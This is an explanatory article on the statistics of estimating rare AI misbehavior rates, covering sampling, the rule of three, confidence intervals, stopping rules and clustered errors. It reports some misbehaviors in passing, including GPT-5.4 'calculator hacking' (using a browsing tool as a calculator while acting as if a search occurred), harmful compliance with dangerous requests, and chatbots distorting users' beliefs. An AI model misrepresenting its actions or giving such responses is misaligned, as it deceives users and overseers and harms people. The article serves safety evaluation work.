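# Estimating how often an AI model misbehaves when misbehavior is rare, and whether a fix has reduced it

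## What does it mean to say that a model misbehaves once in a million times?

Rare-behavior estimation is measuring how often an AI language model does something its developers have tried to train out of it, when it does so too rarely for an ordinary test to catch. A language model is a program that takes in text (a query, or prompt) and produces a response one piece, or token, at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution that it computes from all the text so far. Developers train a model not to explain how to make dangerous chemicals, for example, or to deceive users about what it has done. The training makes such responses unlikely but rarely impossible, since a random draw can still land on an unlikely response.

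How rarely a model misbehaves matters because people use models so much. Users sent ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A year later, OpenAI reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Evaluation sets typically hold only hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model. A developer deciding whether to release a model, or whether a fix worked, therefore needs to estimate the rate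 of misbehavior that testers may never have seen. "Once in a million times" is an incomplete estimate because it doesn't specify what is being counted.

### Two random draws and a label

Both the query a model receives and the response it gives are random. The query depends on who is using the model and for what. The possible queries and their frequencies make up the query distribution, written $D$. The model then samples a response, so the same query can produce different responses. Finally, a judge (a person or, more often, another language model or a classifier) labels the response 1 if it shows the target behavior, meaning the kind of output the testers want to count, and 0 if it does not. Judges make mistakes, and when the behavior is rare, these mistakes can outnumber the true cases, but the standard definitions treat the labels as correct.

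The second draw is easy to forget because most tests take one response per query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models without using a jailbreak (special wording to get around the safety training). They first took a single "greedy" response to each request, for which the model picks the most probable token at every step, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers then sampled 10,000 random responses to each of the same requests, the same model gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests.

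For a fixed query $x$, the chance that a sampled response $o$ shows the behavior is what Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability (Angell and colleagues call it query risk):

$$p(x) = \Pr[\,B(o) = 1 \mid x\,]$$

where $B$ is the judge's label. The behavior rate averages this over the queries that actually arrive:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\,p(x)\,]$$

If 1% of queries in a population have an elicitation probability of 0.1 and the other 99% have zero, the behavior rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one response in a thousand. Because this rate is an average, it doesn't show how the probability varies between queries. Jones and colleagues define three further quantities that recover some of that information.

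Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among $n$ queries:

$$\max_{1 \le i \le n} p(x_i)$$

In the toy population, the worst-query risk in a test is 0.1 if the test includes a risky query and zero otherwise. A test of 100 queries has a 63% chance of including one.

Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold $\tau$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,p(x) > \tau\,]$$

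The name "behavior frequency" can be slightly misleading, because it refers to a fraction of queries, while the behavior rate is a fraction of responses. In the toy population, the behavior frequency is 1% when $\tau$ is 0.05, which is ten times the behavior rate. When $\tau$ is 0.5, the behavior frequency is zero, although the model still misbehaves once in a thousand responses.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ queries gets one response:

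$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)$$

If 1,000 queries from the toy population happen to include exactly ten risky ones, the aggregate risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

Two other populations have the same behavior rate as the toy population. In one, every query has an elicitation probability of 0.001. In the other, one query in a thousand elicits the misbehavior every time and the rest never do.

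| | 1% of queries at 0.1 (toy population) | All queries at 0.001 | 0.1% of queries at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Riskiest query in the population | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Behavior frequency, threshold 0.05 | 1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Chance of a failure in ten responses to the riskiest query | 65% | 1% | 100% |
| Chance of a failure in 1,000 fresh queries, one response each | 63% | 63% | 63% |

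The bottom row is the same throughout because, when queries arrive independently, the chance of no failure, averaged over which queries turn up, is $(1-R)^n$, which depends on the population only through its behavior rate. The three populations are therefore equally likely to produce a failure in one pass through ordinary traffic. They differ for anyone who can choose the queries or repeat them. A malicious user who finds a risky query in the toy population needs about ten attempts with it to get a failure, while in the evenly spread population no query is riskier than the rest. A filter that recognized the risky 1% would end the problem in the toy population, but no filter on queries would help when all of them are equally risky.

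The population on the right of the table is less artificial than it looks. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies models that always output the most probable token. Such a model is deterministic, so every elicitation probability is 0 or 1. The only randomness is in which query arrives, and behavior frequency and behavior rate are the same.

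### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

Suppose the behavior rate is one in a million and a million independent queries arrive in a day, each answered once. The expected number of failures is $nR = 1$. The chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

When failures average one a day, about 37% of days have none, another 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more, which offsets the days with none.

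In a footnote about this case, Angell and colleagues treat the chance of at least one misbehavior as approximately equal to the expected number, writing $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx n\varepsilon = 1$. The approximation is good when $n\varepsilon$ is small. At 0.01, for example, the true chance is 0.00995. But when $n\varepsilon$ is 1, the true chance is about 63%, while the approximation gives 100%. Their argument still holds because it needs only the expected count. However, a reader who took the footnote literally would expect misbehavior every day, when at this rate more than a third of days have none.

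If one of the largest services handles 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 2,500 expected failures a day, and a day without any is virtually impossible. A rate of one in a billion means 2.5 expected failures a day and a 92% chance of at least one. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) work with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, and describe such events as "eventual certainties" under large-scale use. Simply counting failures in tests cannot measure rates nearly as low as one in a billion. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model answers past users' conversations, and the company does not expect it to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behavior at that limit would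 occur about 12,500 times a day among 2.5 billion messages.

The expected count is the same whether or not failures are independent, but the 63% figure assumes they are. Suppose an automated program sends each dangerous query ten times, and the model fails all ten times. An average of one failure a day then means a burst of ten failures about every ten days. The chance of any failure on a given day drops to about 10%, even though the behavior rate is unchanged.

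### What has to be stated along with the rate

A model's misbehavior rate depends on how the misbehavior is defined, which responses are counted and how they are labeled. For example, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind OpenAI's method, reports that GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking" 35.2 times per 100,000 final responses in ChatGPT conversations. The term means using a web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if a search had taken place. The count includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, employee and business traffic, conversations with attached files and requests through OpenAI's programming interface. A second model, GPT-5 Thinking, labeled the responses under fixed instructions.

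The misbehavior rate probably depends most on the query distribution. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. If software development made up a larger share of use, the overall rate would fall with no change to the model. Similarly, doubling the share of risky queries in the toy population from 1% to 2% doubles the behavior rate.

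Test sets that developers deliberately make hard are an extreme case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 91% compliance with desired behavior on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm, and the company warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. Even a small change in wording can change the rate. Angell and colleagues estimated Llama-3.1-8B's elicitation probability at about 1.4 in ten million for one harmful request and at 1.4 in a thousand for a paraphrase of it.

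The rate also depends on sampling settings, above all temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across the 20 runs. At temperature 1.0 alone, 12% to 24% of prompts changed label between seeds. At temperature 0, where the model should be deterministic, 5% to 12% still did, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding and inconsistency in the judge. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, possibly because the responses were less coherent, so harm did not simply increase with randomness.

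The rate also depends on how the behavior is defined. In Larsen's closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, the judge labeled 5.9% of responses as full compliance and 10.9% as partial, meaning limited information with caveats. The model's failure rate is about 6% if only full compliance counts, and about 17% if partial compliance counts too. More than one definition can be reasonable. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048%.

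Finally, the rate depends on whether the unit counted is a response, a conversation, a user or a whole task. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. These figures measure distress in users rather than misbehavior by the model, but the same arithmetic applies. A user who sends many messages in a week is counted even if only one of them shows these signs. For suicide, the company gave 0.05% of messages and 0.15% of users, but these two figures can't be converted into each other because they differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

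Converting a rate per response into a rate per conversation is hard even when the definition of misbehavior stays the same. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety over many turns of conversation, uses a standard inequality called the union bound, under which the chance of at least one unsafe response in a conversation is at most the sum of the chances at each turn. For twenty responses at a behavior rate of 0.001, that bound is 2%. If each query is drawn independently from the toy population, the true chance is just under 2%. If people instead stick to one subject, so that 1% of conversations consist entirely of risky queries and the rest contain none, the chance per conversation is 0.01 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 0.9%. The same rate per response can therefore produce rates per conversation that differ by more than a factor of two.

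Some behaviors have no meaningful rate per response. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports on nine widely used chatbots in conversation with simulated users who had mental-health vulnerabilities. Risk typically built up over several turns without any single catastrophic response, so a judge checking responses one at a time would largely miss it.

The gap between units is even wider for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, running commands and editing files as they go. Williams and colleagues note that a typical run can involve hundreds of these actions. If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a task of 300 actions goes wrong about three times in ten thousand. A customer who thinks in tasks would therefore see a failure rate about 300 times the rate a developer quotes per action.

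## How much can ordinary sampling show, and what do zero failures prove?

The most direct way to measure a behavior rate is naive sampling: draw $n$ queries from the query distribution, take one response to each, count the failures $k$, and estimate the rate as $k/n$. Suppose that the judge never makes a mistake and that the samples are independent, which repeated responses to one prompt would not be. Chance is then the only source of error, and the binomial distribution describes it exactly. If the true rate is $R$, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is

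$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

An error of one in a million hardly matters when the rate is one in a hundred, but it is as large as the rate itself when the rate is one in a million. For rare behaviors the useful figure is therefore the relative error:

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{R} = \sqrt{\frac{1-R}{nR}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{nR}}$$

With $n$ samples and a failure rate of $R$, the expected number of failures is $nR$. The precision of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures, which means 100 million samples if the rate is one in a million. With only a million samples, the expected number of failures is one, so the estimate will be zero, correct, or at least double the true rate.

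The same arithmetic applies to a single prompt. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per request, which would yield one failure on average if the elicitation probability were one in ten thousand. Smaller budgets are common. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives ten responses per prompt as an example of a reasonable budget. If the elicitation probability is one in a million, ten responses have a one in 100,000 chance of including a failure.

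### The rule of three

A test that finds no failures gives an estimate of zero, which is almost certainly wrong for a model that draws its responses at random. But the test does rule out high rates, because a high rate would probably have produced a failure. If the rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean samples in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean test:

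$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, zero failures in $n$ trials puts a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

| Rate | Samples to measure it with 10% relative error | Clean samples to show the rate is lower |
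|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

The sample counts in the right-hand column are enough only if the test finds no failures. A model whose true rate is one in three million meets the one-in-a-million target, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through three million samples without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate has to be around one in 30 million. Testers who want to allow for one failure need about 4.7 million samples to reach the same bound.

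The rule comes from medicine, where small trials often find no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of zero complications in more than 30 patients. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, used the exact formula to plan trials at other confidence levels. The cancer drug cisplatin causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% with 90% confidence. Seven patients are enough because 31% is such a high rate to rule out.

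The "95%" means that, over many tests, bounds computed this way will lie above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The probability that this particular model's rate is below $3/n$ also depends on what was known about the model beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

Some software reports a two-sided interval instead, which leaves 2.5% for error at each end. Its upper limit solves $(1-p)^n = 0.025$, which gives about $3.7/n$. Two teams that run tests of the same size and see no failures can therefore publish bounds that differ by 23%. The one-sided bound is appropriate if the team only needs to know whether the rate is low enough and chose that bound before seeing the results.

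An upper bound can also mislead when people use it as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulatory guidance uses the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that were not seen in trials and surfaced only after a drug went on sale, which can make them look more common than they are. Similarly, if a model has 100 clean samples for one behavior and 10,000 for another, the bounds are 3% and 0.03%. The first behavior isn't necessarily more common, because the difference comes entirely from the amount of testing.

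### How far a clean test should shift an opinion

Safety reports often claim that a new model misbehaves half as often as an old one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean test supports the lower of two such rates. If the rates are $p$ and $p/2$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

and multiplying the prior odds on the higher rate by this number gives the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on 520 prompts shifts even odds to about 14 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. If they are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77, and someone who began with even odds should still give the higher rate a 43% chance. For one in a million against one in two million, even a factor of two takes 1.4 million clean samples.

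A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean run, depending on the rates being compared. If the possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, one failure in 520 samples raises the odds on the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, more than a clean run would lower them. If they are 1% and 0.5%, one failure favors the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1, because we would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Kaur treats whether a model is capable of the behavior at all as a separate question. One reproducible failure can settle that question, while a clean run provides almost no evidence about it when the behavior is rare.

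Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The number of trials that is feasible depends on the budget. Kaur gives 100,000 as an example of a feasible limit, but Angell and colleagues drew about 3.1 million responses from each of five fairly small models.

### Four intervals for the same count

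Tests that find a few failures need an interval around the estimate. Four methods are common, and they differ most when failures are few.

The Wald interval is the textbook one, and it relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent samples follow a bell curve. With $\hat p = k/n$, it runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

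The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve, but it asks of each candidate rate whether the observed count lies within 1.96 of the standard errors that this rate would imply. With $z = 1.96$, the answer is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval uses the binomial distribution itself. It includes every rate at which a count of $k$ or more and a count of $k$ or fewer would each have at least a 2.5% chance. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing the tester's initial beliefs about the rate. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, the updated belief is a beta distribution, $\mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\ 1+n-k)$, and the interval spans its middle 95%.

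For 10,000 samples, the four methods give these 95% intervals, in failures per 10,000 responses:

| Method | 0 failures | 1 failure | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 to 0 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 3.81 to 16.19 |
| Wilson | 0 to 3.84 | 0.18 to 5.66 | 5.43 to 18.40 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 3.69 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 4.80 to 18.38 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03 to 3.69 | 0.24 to 5.57 | 5.49 to 18.38 |

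The Wald interval is useless at zero failures because it has no width, and at one failure it includes negative rates. By ten failures, the other three methods give nearly the same intervals.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 datasets of each size: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

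That recommendation doesn't fully apply to rare behaviors. Few of the simulated rates were near zero, and the Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulation drew its rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Further simulations with other distributions also centered on rates far from zero. The binomial formula gives each interval's coverage at lower rates. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and the test has 10,000 samples, the Wald interval contains the true rate 63% of the time, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals 92%, and Clopper-Pearson 98%. If the true rate is one in a million, the Bayesian interval in the table never contains it, because even with zero failures the interval starts at 2.5 in a million. A one-sided Bayesian interval that starts at zero fixes this. For a cautious claim about a rare behavior, Clopper-Pearson's extra width is worth accepting,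 since its coverage never drops below 95%.

Even a one-sided Bayesian bound depends heavily on the prior when there are no failures. After 10,000 clean samples, the uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 3.0 per 10,000. The Jeffreys prior gives 1.9 per 10,000. It is a common alternative that also aims to be neutral but puts more weight near 0 and 1. A tester whose prior is equivalent to 100,000 earlier clean samples, perhaps from a very similar model, gets 0.27 per 10,000, only slightly below the 0.30 the prior already implied. The uniform prior isn't neutral about rare behavior, because it gives only a one-in-a-million chance that the rate is below one in a million.

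Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, conclude from such disagreements that analysts should put what they know into the prior. They warn that choosing a vague prior and a 95% upper bound to be safe can backfire when the number is used in a later decision, and they would rather analysts be "candid than conservative". This is good advice when the prior knowledge is solid. With a new AI model, the developer and an outside critic may start from very different beliefs, and 10,000 samples without a failure won't make them agree. Reporting the raw counts lets each of them calculate an estimate from their own prior.

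### When testers stop at a failure

All these intervals assume that the tester chose $n$ in advance. In practice, testers often sample until something goes wrong and then stop to investigate. If the first failure comes at sample $N$, the obvious estimate is $1/N$, but its average over many such tests is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \frac{R\,\ln(1/R)}{1-R}$$

For a rate of one in a million, that is 13.8 times the true rate. The median estimate is only about 1.4 times the true rate, but an occasional early failure produces a very large estimate. Under this rule, the Wilson interval for one failure in $N$ samples misses the true rate about 17% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

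The Clopper-Pearson interval is wide enough to remain valid under that rule, but not under repeated checking. Suppose the true rate is exactly one in a million, and after every failure a tester runs an exact test, at the 5% level, of whether the rate is higher, stopping as soon as a result is significant. The chance of a false alarm is 5% at the first failure, 8.6% by the second and 14% by the fifth, and it keeps growing because each check adds another chance of error. Repeated checking can also make the model look better than it is. If a developer responds to each failure with a patch that does nothing and starts a new run of three million samples, each run has a 5% chance of showing no failures, and the chance that at least one of 14 runs shows none is 51%.

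Stopping early does no harm if the plan allows for it. For example, a tester can plan to stop at the first failure and pass the model only after three million clean samples. A model that fails once in a million samples on average still has only a 5% chance of passing. Testers can also stop after a fixed number of failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe hardware tests that end at the $r$-th failure, with $r$ chosen to limit the risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. For model responses, $(r-1)/(N-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate when $r$ is at least 2, where $N$ is the number of responses sampled. Stopping at the hundredth failure gives a relative error of about 10%, whatever the rate is.

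Testers who want to be free to stop at any time need a sequential interval, also called a confidence sequence, which has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every sample size at once. One construction compares how well a candidate rate $R$ explains the data with how well all possible rates explain it on average:

$$M_n(R) = \frac{\int_0^1 q^k(1-q)^{n-k}\,dq}{R^k(1-R)^{n-k}}$$

If $R$ is the true rate, $M_n$ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game that starts with one dollar. Its expected value stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. After each sample, the interval consists of all the values of $R$ for which $M_n$ is below 20. Because the 5% limit covers the whole run, the tester can check the interval after every sample and stop for any reason.

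Being free to check the results at any time makes the upper bound looser. With zero failures, it is about $\ln(20(n+1))/n$, which after 10,000 clean samples is 12.2 per 10,000, about four times the rule-of-three bound. Scheduling a few checks in advance and dividing the 5% error probability equally among them gives a tighter bound. With three checks, the bound after a clean run is about $4.1/n$.

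### What software engineers concluded

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would take ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average to fail for the first time. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

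They examined two ways around this and rejected both. One was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. The other was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and combine their outputs by majority vote. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two of the three would fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly takes as much testing as measuring the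 whole system. The same objection applies to multiplying a language model's failure rate by the rate at which a safety filter misses failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees a program run for $t$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is only 50%. For model responses with a uniform prior, the chance that the next $m$ are clean after $n$ clean ones is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After a clean test of 10,000 samples, the chance of no failures in the next million queries is therefore about 1%. Strong prior beliefs can raise that figure, but then the confidence comes mostly from those beliefs and not from the test. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds that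 a system will last a million hours after a clean test of 1,000 hours must have believed, before the test, that it had a 46% chance of lasting that long.

Language models are easier to test than flight computers because testers can generate many responses at once, without waiting for real time to pass. Butler and Finelli accepted that very low failure rates might be measurable in a system that receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after 20 years and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible. They added that the doubt is then whether the test setup, and the "oracle" that decides whether each output is correct, can be trusted. They also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence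 and how much confidence the claim needs.

Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds of evidence that could supplement testing:

- **A good record with similar products.** Starting from ignorance, if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Five successes leave a one in seven chance of failure, even assuming that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of that resemblance for software.
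- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.
- **Small changes to a trusted design.** This works if engineers understand how the parts interact, but a fix to complex software can introduce a new fault.

Combining these with a long clean test justifies more confidence than any of them alone, though they think not enough to establish a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. Their 2011 article puts more weight on stating how confident one is in a claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) treats this question formally. If an expert is 99% sure that a failure rate is below one in a million, and can say nothing about the remaining 1%, the chance that the next response fails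 could be as high as about 1%, far above one in a million.

The supplement that requires the least evidence is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear power stations, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate protective systems.

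## Should a thousand samples from one prompt count as a thousand observations?

A thousand samples from one prompt count as a thousand observations only if every prompt is equally risky. The formulas for naive sampling assume that each response comes from a new query, but good test prompts are often scarce, so testers take many responses to each. A tester who draws one query from the toy population, where 1% of queries are risky, and samples it a thousand times has a 99% chance of seeing no failures and a 1% chance of seeing about a hundred. The estimated rate is then either zero or about 0.1, when the true rate is 0.001. More samples from that prompt wouldn't help, because the error comes from which prompt the tester drew.

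### Two sources of variance

Suppose a tester draws $K$ prompts independently from the query distribution, takes $m$ responses to each, and averages all the labels. If prompt $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, its observed failure share varies around $p_i$ with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/m$. The $p_i$ also vary from prompt to prompt. The law of total variance says that these two contributions add:

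$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Km}, \qquad \sigma_b^2 = \mathrm{Var}(p), \quad \sigma_w^2 = \mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-prompt variance and $\sigma_w^2$ the average within-prompt variance. Extra samples per prompt shrink only the second term.

In the toy population, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.01 × 0.1² − 0.001² = 0.000099, and $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009. With 1,000 prompts and 100 samples each, the variance is 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.9 × 10⁻⁸, so the standard error is about 0.00033. A tester who treats the 100,000 responses as independent gets a standard error of 0.0001 and understates the variance by a factor of about 11.

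This factor is the design effect. Because $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2$ always equals $R(1-R)$, dividing the true variance by the naive one gives

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

where $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike two responses to the same prompt are. The three populations from the first section have the same behavior rate but very different design effects:

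| 1,000 prompts, 100 samples each | 1% of queries at 0.1 (toy population) | All queries at 0.001 | 0.1% of queries at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation $\rho$ | 0.099 | 0 | 1 |
| Design effect | 10.8 | 1 | 100 |
| True standard error | 0.00033 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Equivalent independent observations | 9,250 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

By the same formula, a thousand samples from one toy prompt count as about ten independent observations. Precision depends mostly on the number of risky prompts in the test rather than the number of failures. The toy test produces about 100 failures, which would normally give a relative error of 10%, but because they come from about ten prompts, the relative error is 33%.

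This mistake does the most damage when a test finds no failures. A test of 100 toy prompts with 1,000 samples each has a 37% chance of including no risky prompt, and therefore no failures. Applying the rule of three to all 100,000 responses would then give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, when the true rate is 100 in 100,000. Counting each prompt once gives a bound of $3/K$ for $K$ prompts, or 3% here, which holds however the risk is spread across prompts.

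### Standard errors that allow for grouping

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a standard correction from the social sciences to language-model testing. If $s_{i,c}$ is the $i$-th score in cluster $c$ and there are $n$ scores in all, the clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Bigl(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar s)\Bigr)^2}$$

Deviations are summed within each cluster before squaring, so unrelated ones tend to cancel and ones in the same direction build up. When each cluster is one prompt with $m$ responses, the formula amounts to computing each prompt's failure share and measuring how much those shares differ. Miller's clusters were instead groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each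 math problem in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

The method assumes that the clusters are independent draws from a larger population and that there are many of them. For rare behaviors, many clusters must also contain failures. If no prompt produces a failure, the clustered standard error is zero. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts with all their responses, also gives an interval of zero width in that case. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an artificial cluster to the data before resampling. This would prevent the zero-width interval, but the width would then depend on what the artificial cluster contains.

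Hierarchical models also describe how risk varies between prompts. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents a framework for such models. A simple version gives each prompt its own log-odds of failure, $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \mu + u_i$, where the $u_i$ follow a bell curve whose spread the model estimates from the data. The model pulls each prompt's estimate toward the average, most strongly for prompts with few samples. This "partial pooling" makes better use of small samples. The same structure extends to prompts within topics or tasks within domains.

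In return, the tester has to assume a shape for the distribution of risk and a prior for its parameters. Both matter more when failures are rare:

- **Shape.** Suppose the typical prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, the behavior rate is about seven times that. If the standard deviation is 3, the rate is about 80 times as high, because a few risky prompts dominate the average. A test with a handful of failures can't tell these cases apart.
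- **Prior.** In one worked example, Luettgau and colleagues give the overall log-odds a standard normal prior, which puts 95% of the probability between 12% and 88%. This is reasonable for a benchmark score, but a rate of one in a million lies almost 14 standard deviations from the center. They recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, which would catch the problem.
- **Weights.** The same example has 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the model's overall score falls midway between the two domains. A behavior rate has to weight each domain by its share of the query distribution instead.

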